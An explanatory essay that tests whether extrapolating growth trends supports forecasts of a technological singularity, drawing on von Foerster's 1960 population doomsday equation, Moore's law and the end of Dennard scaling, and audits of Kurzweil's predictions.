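# Is extrapolating technological trends a sound way to forecast transformative change? A comparison with climate and nuclear risk

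## How a trend becomes a forecast, and what can justify it

Technological forecasting means trying to predict what future machines will be able to do and when. Forecasters often extrapolate, by finding a pattern in past measurements and extending it to dates beyond the data. The most ambitious use of extrapolation is to forecast a technological singularity, a point at which accelerating progress produces greater-than-human intelligence and a break with all earlier human history.

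Critics dismiss that forecast as speculation. Defenders answer that climate change and nuclear war are also deeply uncertain, yet governments take both seriously. This answer is fair only if all three forecasts have comparable support, and the shape of a curve alone provides little support.

### Three growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same proportion in equal periods of time, so its doubling time is constant. If N is the quantity and r its growth rate, then dN/dt = rN, and if N starts at 1, then N = e^(rt).

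In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest case is dN/dt = rN², which from a start of 1 gives N = 1/(1 − rt). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and N reaches infinity at t = 1/r. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola fitted to real data must fail by that date at the latest.

Logistic growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the term falls to zero and growth stops. *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, an essay in Scientific American, gives the textbook example of deer that reach a new island. They multiply quickly while food is plentiful, then more slowly as they use it up.

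Early data isn't enough to distinguish an exponential curve from a logistic one. Suppose three curves start at 1 and double about once a year at first. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 1,000, and one has a ceiling of a million. Their initial growth rates agree to within a tenth of a percent.

| Years (about) | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
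| 3.3 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 999 |
| 13.3 | 10,000 | 909 | 9,901 |

An observer whose measurements are good to about 10% would struggle to tell the columns apart for six and a half years, while the quantity grew almost a hundredfold. At ten years the lower ceiling has cost half the expected value, and a little over three years later the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of eleven. Hyperbolas of the simple kind give themselves away much sooner: from the same start, the hyperbola reads 3.3 when the exponential reads 2, and it reaches infinity before the exponential gets to 3. (Milder hyperbolas, in which growth depends on a power of N only slightly above 1, stay near the exponential for longer.)

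The Scientific American essay argues that Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller components on computer chips, is just the straightest part of a logistic curve, shown without the slow start and the levelling off. That is probably true of nearly every growth trend, since nothing physical grows forever. But it is not much help to a forecaster without an estimate of where growth will level off, which could be at a thousand times the starting value or a million times. A forecaster who needs only one more factor of ten has to know whether the trend will level off before then.

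### The singularity hypothesis

The core argument for the singularity hypothesis starts from a definition rather than an extrapolated trend. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good defended speculating about this because he thought the early stages of any endeavour need more speculation than the later ones.

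The argument lacks a number for how much harder each round of improvement is than the last. If every round brings at least the same proportional gain in the same time, growth is exponential or faster. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the explosion is the first half of a logistic curve, whose ceiling might be far or only a little above the human level. Good guessed it was "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

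The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added a measured trend to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that is still open. He also quoted Good's forecast that it would more probably than not come within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

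A hardware trend gives a date only when combined with a threshold, such as the computing power needed to match a brain. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where the participants disagreed about this threshold. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubled in power every two years, a factor of a thousand would take ten doublings and put parity in about 2012, while a factor of ten billion would take thirty-three and put it in about 2058. The two groups' forecasts would therefore differ by nearly half a century even if they agreed on the hardware trend.

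To his credit, Vinge described what we would see if his forecast failed. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex chips. The world would have some very powerful machines, none of which ever "woke up".

Later writers multiplied the versions until it was unclear whether they were discussing one idea. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, concluded that careful accounts share three marks:

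- **Acceleration.** Some quantity grows at an increasing pace. Authors disagree about which: for Good it is intelligence, for the inventor Ray Kurzweil computations per second per dollar, for others economic output.
- **Discontinuity.** History reaches a turning point past which earlier experience is no guide. Eden traces the metaphor to black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside, and not to the infinities of mathematics.
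- **Superintelligence.** Minds appear that are so much more capable than human ones that an IQ score stops meaning anything.

One can accept some of these and reject the rest. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as a powerful critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need not be more important than earlier leaps in complexity. The mathematics partly supports him. Every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape at a different scale, so exponential growth can't produce a break by itself. A break has to come from hyperbolic growth or from a threshold, such as the first machine that can take over its own design.

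Eden also distinguishes a singularity of machines, which writers usually present as a danger, from a singularity of enhanced humans, which they usually present as a promise. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Three of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge lists depend heavily on computer hardware, but the fourth, biological improvement of the human brain, does not.

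Transformative change is a weaker claim than any of this. It means change on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger, and it requires neither superintelligence nor a point beyond which nobody can predict events. Vinge made much the same distinction when he wrote that, without superhuman minds, there would be only "a glut of technical riches". A logistic ceiling rules out infinite growth, but growth that levels off after a thousandfold increase could still be transformative, depending on the quantity.

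### What entitles anyone to extend a pattern

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies the belief that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning can't justify the belief, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience can't justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes what it is meant to prove, that the future will conform to the past. Hume accepted that people go on expecting bread to nourish them, and he attributed the expectation to habit.

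The objection that past trends don't guarantee future ones proves too much, because it applies equally to our expectation that bread will nourish us tomorrow. Forecasters need a way to tell good extrapolations from bad ones, and Hume's problem of induction doesn't provide one because it applies to both.

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) compares two inferences of the same form. One concludes that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The first is safe enough for chemistry textbooks and the second is fragile, so the form can't be what makes the first one good. Norton explains the difference by facts about the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures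 of hydrocarbons.

Norton holds that all inductive inference depends on facts about the particular domain, not on a universal rule. On this view, a trend supports a forecast only if facts about its domain support its continuation. Usually these are facts about the mechanism that produces the trend. For example, bacteria in a fresh dish double at regular intervals because each cell divides in two, and the amount of food limits how many bacteria the dish can support. Someone who knows both facts can estimate roughly how long the doubling will last, which they couldn't do from the growth chart alone.

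Norton's remarks on curve fitting apply to trend charts. People often prefer the straightest line through the data because it is the simplest, but whether a law looks straight depends on the choice of variables. Exponential growth curves upwards on a linear scale and is straight on a logarithmic one. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is good evidence that growth has been exponential so far, but it doesn't by itself give a reason for the growth to continue.

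Share prices show how much a forecast depends on the mechanism thought to be behind the data. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, describes chartists, stock-market analysts who hold that an established trend tends to continue and who appeal to the psychology of traders to explain why. Random-walk theorists study the same charts and hold that the next price move is independent of the last one. They argue that if traders could be sure a price was about to rise, they would already have bid it up, so competition removes any pattern that an ordinary investor could use. The two schools have disagreed for decades, and Norton thinks only further facts about markets can settle the dispute.

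The theory faces a regress, because people learn the facts that license an induction through other inductions, which rest on other facts. Norton argued in 2003 that this regress merely describes how scientists ordinarily justify their claims, and that it might end harmlessly, but he left open how it ends. In a later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, he grants that he still needs to answer critics on this point.

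A more important objection here is that some inductions seem rational even though nobody knows the relevant local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a defence of Norton, follows the philosopher Thomas Kelly in treating this as the natural place to attack the material theory. Such cases are familiar in technology, where a cost can fall steadily for years before anyone has a good explanation.

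In Norton's view, a factual belief that an expert mechanic's method is reliable justifies trusting the mechanic's diagnosis without following the reasoning. A forecaster who can't explain a trend might reply in a similar way, by appealing to how many past trends of the same type (the reference class) continued, and for how long. Researchers can test a forecasting method with a hindcast, in which they apply it to data from before some past date and compare the result with what happened next. Such a record gives the forecast some support, though arguably less than a known mechanism would, since the record may not extend as far as the forecast does.

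Expert agreement needs similar backing. Eden likens the dispute over AI to the public "debates" on climate change, where, he says, specialists agree far more than the headlines suggest. But nobody has a track record of predicting when singularities will happen, so agreement about the date would be weak evidence unless the experts also knew something about the mechanism.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

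A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability, while a projection is a claim about what will happen if stated conditions hold. The World Bank's climate guidance explains that projections depend on assumptions about social and technological developments that may never come about, and warns that a projection becomes a prediction once someone brands it "most likely". A scenario describes the conditions themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario in its *Annex I Glossary* as a plausible description of the future that follows from a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

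"Chip makers keep investing as they do now" is part of a scenario. "If they do, computing power per dollar will rise a thousandfold in twenty years" is a projection. The same claim without the "if" clause is a forecast.

Good's paper contains a projection that an intelligence explosion will follow if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, and a forecast that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but the projection has not been refuted. This is not evidence for the projection, because a projection can't fail if its condition is never met.

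### Support for belief and support for action

People also act on claims they think are probably false, as when they buy fire insurance. The IPCC considers outcomes with a low or poorly known probability if the consequences would be very large. That seems sensible, but it needs some limit, because with large enough stakes this kind of arithmetic can justify almost any expense. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth in building it. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost. Good also wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, since it might make the human race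 redundant.

Facts about the domain can't determine where the limit should be. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton, argues more broadly that the main controversies over induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims. Whether or not that is true of induction in general, it is surely true of decisions about how to act. The price history of computer chips can't determine how much evidence a government should want before it spends money.

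Any forecast of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it rests on a known mechanism, a record of similar trends, or only the shape of the curve. The second is how strong that support must be to justify acting on the forecast, given the downsides of acting and the possible harm from waiting.

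## The 1960 equation that put a population doomsday in November 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published an equation for human population that fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates and reached infinity in late 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) proposed a mechanism as well as a curve, so it nominally met Norton's demand for facts about the domain. The equation gave roughly the right population for about three decades, but then failed completely.

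Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

### Deriving the equation

The derivation starts from dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, growth is exponential, and if a falls steadily as N rises, growth is logistic. Von Foerster and his students accepted the logistic curve for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, but they thought humans were different because humans communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then have better technology and live better, so a should rise with N:

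a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

and integrating gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

As the date t approaches t₀, the denominator goes to zero and the population to infinity. The paper's name for t₀ is "doomsday". The growth rate at any moment is k/(t₀ − t), so the population always doubles in a fixed fraction of the time left. When k is close to 1, that fraction is about a half. (The paper prints 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

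### Fitting it to two thousand years of estimates

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, mostly out of encyclopaedias, almanacs and official yearbooks, and dropped any that looked like cross-references to one another. The best fit had these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
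- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average (root mean square). Since k is so close to 1, the equation simplifies to the rule that the world's population is about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

The margin of 5.5 years can mislead because it measures only how precisely the data fix t₀ if the equation is right. It leaves out the chance that population growth stops following the equation. The paper's claim that the forecast went only 4% beyond the data can also mislead. It is true in years, but the fitted curve doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and then infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

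The paper also includes a sort of hindcast, according to which Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the evidence of their day. If so, one curve fits the whole period. But this only checks that the estimated date was stable. A proper hindcast would have compared populations predicted from earlier data with those recorded later.

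Running the equation backwards gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his students readily admitted this and explained that the equation's assumption that people communicate loses its meaning in the remote past. So they knew that the equation was reliable only where that assumption held.

The exact day was a joke. The New York Times reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a Science article quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). That day was also his birthday. The central estimate of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of error of 5.5 years either way makes the exact day meaningless.

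### Three decades of success

The predictions below come from putting the middle of each year into the fitted equation. The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

The equation's population estimate is 7% too low for 1960, 11% too low for 1975 and 14% too high for 2000. For 2020, the estimate is 3.6 times the real population.

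The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote two years after publication that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". It did prove unreliable, but this took over thirty years to show. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the real population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993.

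In 1993 the equation's figure was within about 1% of the real population, but only because the two curves were crossing. By then the equation implied growth of 3% a year, while real growth was about half that and falling.

The growth rate showed much earlier that the equation was failing. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that real growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. By the mid-1970s it had dropped below the rate in the equation, and the gap kept widening. The real population still took almost twenty years to fall below the curve, because it had started out above it.

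Doubling times show the same thing. According to the mathematician Sarah Hart's *News just in* (2026), the world's population reached one billion in 1805, two billion in 1926, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. The first doubling took 121 years and the second took 48, as one would expect from a hyperbola. According to the equation, the third should have taken less than 27 years, but it also took 48.

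### Why the growth stopped accelerating

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of hunger. Hart reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, while yearly births fell from 32 per thousand people to 16. The 1960 paper sided with the optimists who expected technology to keep feeding a growing population, and that expectation has broadly held up.

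The paper's mechanism was a loop in which more people produce better technology, better technology improves living conditions, and better conditions lead to still more people. Living conditions kept improving, but the last step failed because people responded by having smaller families. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen complains that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That criticism applies to the equation, but it is less fair to the paper as a whole, which ends by discussing how to lower birth rates.

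Could anyone have seen this coming in 1960? Some of it, I think the arithmetic shows, was visible.

Gibbs describes a world in which medicine, sanitation and better food had cut death rates quickly while birth rates stayed high. Falling death rates can raise growth only so far, because a population can't grow faster than its birth rate even if nobody dies. At 32 births per thousand people, the limit is 3.2% a year, and the growth rate in the equation passes that at the end of 1995. The forecast therefore had to fail by about then unless birth rates rose well above their 1960 level.

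As demographers objected at the time, the population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is a much weaker limit, though, because the equation doesn't predict a doubling that fast until 2025.

There were also signs that many women wanted fewer children than they were having. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) found a letter in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, who had read about the forecast. She told him that overpopulation would soon be solved if women could have only the children they wanted, and described the unreliable birth control and the laws that prevented this. One letter can't show how common her view was, but it concerns the link in the loop that later broke, and the 24 population estimates contain no information about that link.

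The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted by Slashdot, calls the equation a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". One such circumstance was the lag between the fall in death rates and the fall in birth rates. During this lag, a population grows faster and faster for a while, which on a chart looks much like the start of a hyperbola.

### What von Foerster meant by it

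In their subtitle, Von Foerster and colleagues projected an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years. In the closing pages, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to a little over two children. Birth rates and family sizes have since fallen by nearly that much without any such central control.

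Scholars still dispute whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. MacEachern points out that von Foerster had trained as a magician and that he defended the article in print without ever admitting to a joke. The archive suggests he enjoyed himself. An early draft said humanity would "choke" to death, which he and his students changed to "be squeezed". He also mistook a joking letter for criticism and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise in a hurry when the editors told him the letter was in jest.

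Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, remembers discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had supported him early in his career. By his account, the paper was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. Rocha draws the larger lesson that past data can't predict systems that adapt.

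Good evidence from the time supports reading the paper as a warning. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. Rocha's larger lesson is harder to find in the text, which plainly extrapolates when it expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will feed people for three more generations because it has done so for a hundred. Whether von Foerster believed the equation doesn't change how well it predicted population.

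### The same loop in economics

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer derived nearly the same equation from economic assumptions in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his model, output is Y = AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and α is between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Kremer assumed that for most of history, any income above subsistence led to more surviving children, until income per person fell back to subsistence. Population then depends only on technology, and N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).

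The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can then use. This makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people. The growth rate of population must then also be proportional to the number of people, so dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, close to the 0.99 he had estimated from his data.

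Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth tended to be faster when there were more people. He also used a test that did not rely on the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By about 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology and population density as they did by size. The sample is very small, and the regions differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. Even so, the comparison gives evidence about the mechanism, which fitting another curve to the same population figures would not. Kremer also let birth rates fall once incomes were high enough, so his full model does not have to predict an infinite population.

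David Roodman applied the idea to world economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates running from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model included random shocks, so it gave a range of dates for output to become infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect that to happen, but he thought the result was a reason to take the possibility of much faster growth seriously.

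This is weaker support than twelve thousand years of data might suggest. For most of that time, estimates of world output are little more than population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence, so the fit partly repeats von Foerster's. Growth in world output has also slowed since the 1960s, from around 5% a year to around 3%, whereas hyperbolic growth would have sped up. Roodman himself noted that recent growth was slower than his model expected. Population growth likewise fell below the rate implied by von Foerster's curve well before total population fell below the curve.

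### Could AI restore the loop?

Rich societies no longer turn extra output into extra people. They turn much of it into machines, such as tractors, that raise output but don't produce ideas. AI that could do research would be a machine that also produces ideas. Extra output would be spent on computers to run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again. The argument requires only that AI can do a researcher's job and that the number of AI researchers grows with spending, even if they are no cleverer than the best human scientists.

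Whether this produces a hyperbola depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which is the number missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose that output is proportional to technology A, and that a fixed share of output pays for AI researchers, so their number is proportional to A as well. Suppose also that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers divided by A^b, where a larger b means that discoveries get harder faster. Then

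dA/dt = cA^(2−b)

Growth is hyperbolic if b is less than 1 and exponential if b is exactly 1. If b is more than 1, growth slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows for any b above zero. So AI could make a large difference without causing an explosion, and anyone predicting an explosion needs evidence that b is below 1, not merely that AI can do research.

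Another objection is that more researchers can't speed up some parts of research, such as running clinical trials and building laboratories or chip factories. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Defenders can answer that robots might take over much of the last tenth, and that research at ten times the present speed might well be transformative even without growth that goes to infinity.

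People's choices broke the population loop, and they could also break the AI loop. The AI loop works only if people keep investing output in more AI researchers, and governments could restrict that or voters could prefer to spend the money on something else. But the AI loop is probably harder to break, because parents in a rich country rarely make money from a third child, whereas a company that expects to profit from more research has a reason to pay for it, especially if its competitors are doing the same.

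Roodman's 2047 can't serve as a date for any of this, because it comes from the record of economies in which only people had ideas. That record doesn't show when AI will be able to do all of a researcher's job, or what the value of b is.

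## Moore's law and Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity

The best-known date for a singularity, 2045, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who based his forecast on the trend in computer chips rather than population or economic output. The chip trend has held up better. Population stopped following von Foerster's equation when people began to have fewer children, whereas chip makers worked for decades to keep their trend going and for part of that time used Moore's law as a plan.

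### What Moore saw in 1965

Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. The points showed the number of components per circuit that made each component cheapest, not the largest circuit anyone could build.

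Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explains why the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per circuit. Adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and package. But a bigger circuit is also more likely to have a defect, and beyond some size the cost of failures outweighs the savings. In 1965 the cheapest size was about 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

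Five points are very few for a thousandfold extrapolation, but Moore also checked whether anything would prevent that growth. With the precision engineers already had, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were usually an inch or more across. Raising the share of working circuits needed engineering effort but no new science. Heat was manageable because a flat chip has a surface to cool, and smaller components can run faster on the same power per unit of area. Norton asks for this kind of fact about the domain, and Moore's facts covered the whole range of the forecast. Moore later recalled that the industry achieved about nine of the ten doublings he had forecast.

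In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Part of the earlier growth had come from packing components more cleverly, and he thought designers had little wasted space left to remove.

### Which parts ended in the mid-2000s

The trend lasted mainly because a smaller transistor was better in nearly every way. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage, and f is the clock speed, the number of steps the chip takes each second. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by s, C is divided by s and V² by s², while f can be multiplied by s. Power per transistor is therefore divided by s², and so is its area. Each generation of chips could thus hold more transistors and run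 them faster without getting hotter.

Around 2005 this stopped working. Voltages had fallen to about one volt and could not fall much further, because transistors built for much lower voltages leak current even when off. At a fixed voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the one it replaces, but in less space. Since s was about 1.4 per generation, the heat from each square millimetre would have doubled each time. To avoid this, chip makers mostly stopped raising the clock speed.

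Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest in 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so clock speed doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, the fastest chips of 2024 would have run at more than 600 gigahertz, but they reached only about 6.

Transistor counts kept rising. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, or many simple ones on a graphics chip, so computing per dollar kept rising for any work that programmers can split into parallel parts. In 2000, clock speed and transistor count both looked like straight lines on a chart, and nobody could tell from the charts alone which line would bend. Someone who knew Dennard's reasoning could at least have asked how much further the voltage could fall.

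The industry's own planning helped sustain Moore's law. From the early 1990s, American chip makers published a roadmap, which later became international, setting out the improvements they would need to keep up with the trend. Makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools could then aim for the same dates. Intel's *Moore's Law* calls the law the principle that would guide microchip development, and the abstract to a 2006 reprint of Moore's paper calls it "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The prophecy was only partly self-fulfilling, since the 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010 and chips did not reach them.

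### The rising cost of each doubling

Keeping up with Moore's law also took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. (They measure the number of "effective" researchers as research spending divided by a skilled wage.) Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in other industries, and Nintil, a blog about science and technology, mentions a follow-up with the same result outside the United States.

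Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". By its count, 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. Going from 32 million to 64 million is a far larger step than going from one to two, so it is perhaps unsurprising that it takes more people. On this view, the mistake was to treat exponential growth as normal.

The projection that chip density would double every two years depended on research effort growing exponentially too. Keeping up the old pace for another forty years would take roughly fifteen times today's research effort. The world will eventually run out of engineers to hire unless machines do some of the research.

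### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) begins *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by complaining that people expect the future to resemble the present. His law begins with feedback. Kurzweil (2004) argues in *2004 : What's Your Law?* that each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods of the stage before, so progress speeds up, first in living things and then in technology. For example, engineers design a new chip using computers built with the previous one.

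Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows a logistic curve. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes a cascade of such curves, in which a new technology begins its steep growth as the old one levels off. The cascade as a whole can then grow exponentially even though each curve in it flattens.

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 computing devices from the past century. *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) counts five technologies on it: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to replace them.

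He then extends the pattern to all of history. According to a summary of a 2005 talk, *Kurzweil's Law*, the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the next 90 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000. These two claims are inconsistent. If the rate has always doubled every ten years, all earlier history adds up to 10/ln 2, or about 14 years of change at today's rate, and the next ten years will bring as much change as everything before them. The 10,000 figure makes sense only if it means years at today's rate, and even then it is somewhat high.

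*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports Kurzweil's forecast that AI will match people at every task by 2029. He expects that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and he calls this the singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil takes the word from the event horizon of a black hole, as Eden does, rather than from a mathematical infinity.

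The feedback gives a reason for progress to speed up, but not for a replacement to be ready each time a technology reaches its limits. Five technologies provide only four examples of such a replacement, all of them in computing. Developments after 2005 support Kurzweil, since parallel chips kept computing per dollar rising after clock speeds stalled. But in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis, a persistent critic, argues that the envelope levels off too, because a cascade of logistic curves adds up to a larger logistic curve with its own ceiling. Neither of them derives the envelope from underlying principles. A longer run of data supports Kurzweil, while Modis can point out that nothing physical grows forever.

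### How his dated predictions turned out

In 1999 Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later scored himself at 86%, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but outsiders have scored him lower.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an audit of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found about half right and half wrong, which he thought pretty good for ten years ahead. For the 2019 predictions, he recruited volunteers. According to *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, each received 105 predictions in random order to mark on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 judgments. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that they rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong.

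The scores depend heavily on how the grader treats predictions with several parts. Armstrong was willing to call one "weakly true" if most of it held. A stricter reader, who required every part to be right, gave Kurzweil only 10 to 20% on the earlier set. Vague wording makes scoring even more subjective. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly unfalsifiable, and that the clear successes tend to be unoriginal.

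Still, the same person organised both audits, and the twenty-year predictions did much worse than the ten-year ones. That is what one would expect if errors build up over time, and it is not encouraging for a forecast made forty years ahead. (One reader of the audits noticed that Kurzweil had mostly gone wrong by expecting too much of hardware and biology, and had done better on software. His critics usually expect the reverse.)

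### Who chooses the milestones

Kurzweil's charts of history use data that Modis collected for a paper in 2002. Modis combined lists of turning points from the Big Bang to the Internet into 28 milestones. He treated them all as equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then

ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the gap to the next. Milestones that come closer together therefore count as faster change by definition. The result depends entirely on which events are on the list.

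The lists were not very good, as Modis himself acknowledges. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objects that Kurzweil claimed 15 independent sources when one was an average of 13 others. Modis had compiled one list from his own guesses and supplied the dates for another. Only one list covered the whole period with its own dates.

Modis grants that memory alone could also explain why the milestones crowd together, because people recall recent events better than distant ones. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the Internet, he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

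The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) raised a similar doubt in *Postscript Re*, asking whether such trends are just lines between arbitrarily chosen points. Kurzweil replied in Edge that the trend becomes clearer as he adds more computers, and that nobody could find a machine from 1901 that competes with one from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, whose speeds and prices anyone can check. It doesn't work for milestones such as the wheel, because nobody has a way to measure their importance.

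Modis did at least turn the two interpretations into forecasts with dates. In the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is slightly less than half the previous one. The gaps therefore add up to a finite time, so the fit has infinitely many milestones before about 2022, just as von Foerster's hyperbola had infinitely many doublings before a fixed date. In the logistic fit, the gaps soon begin to lengthen.

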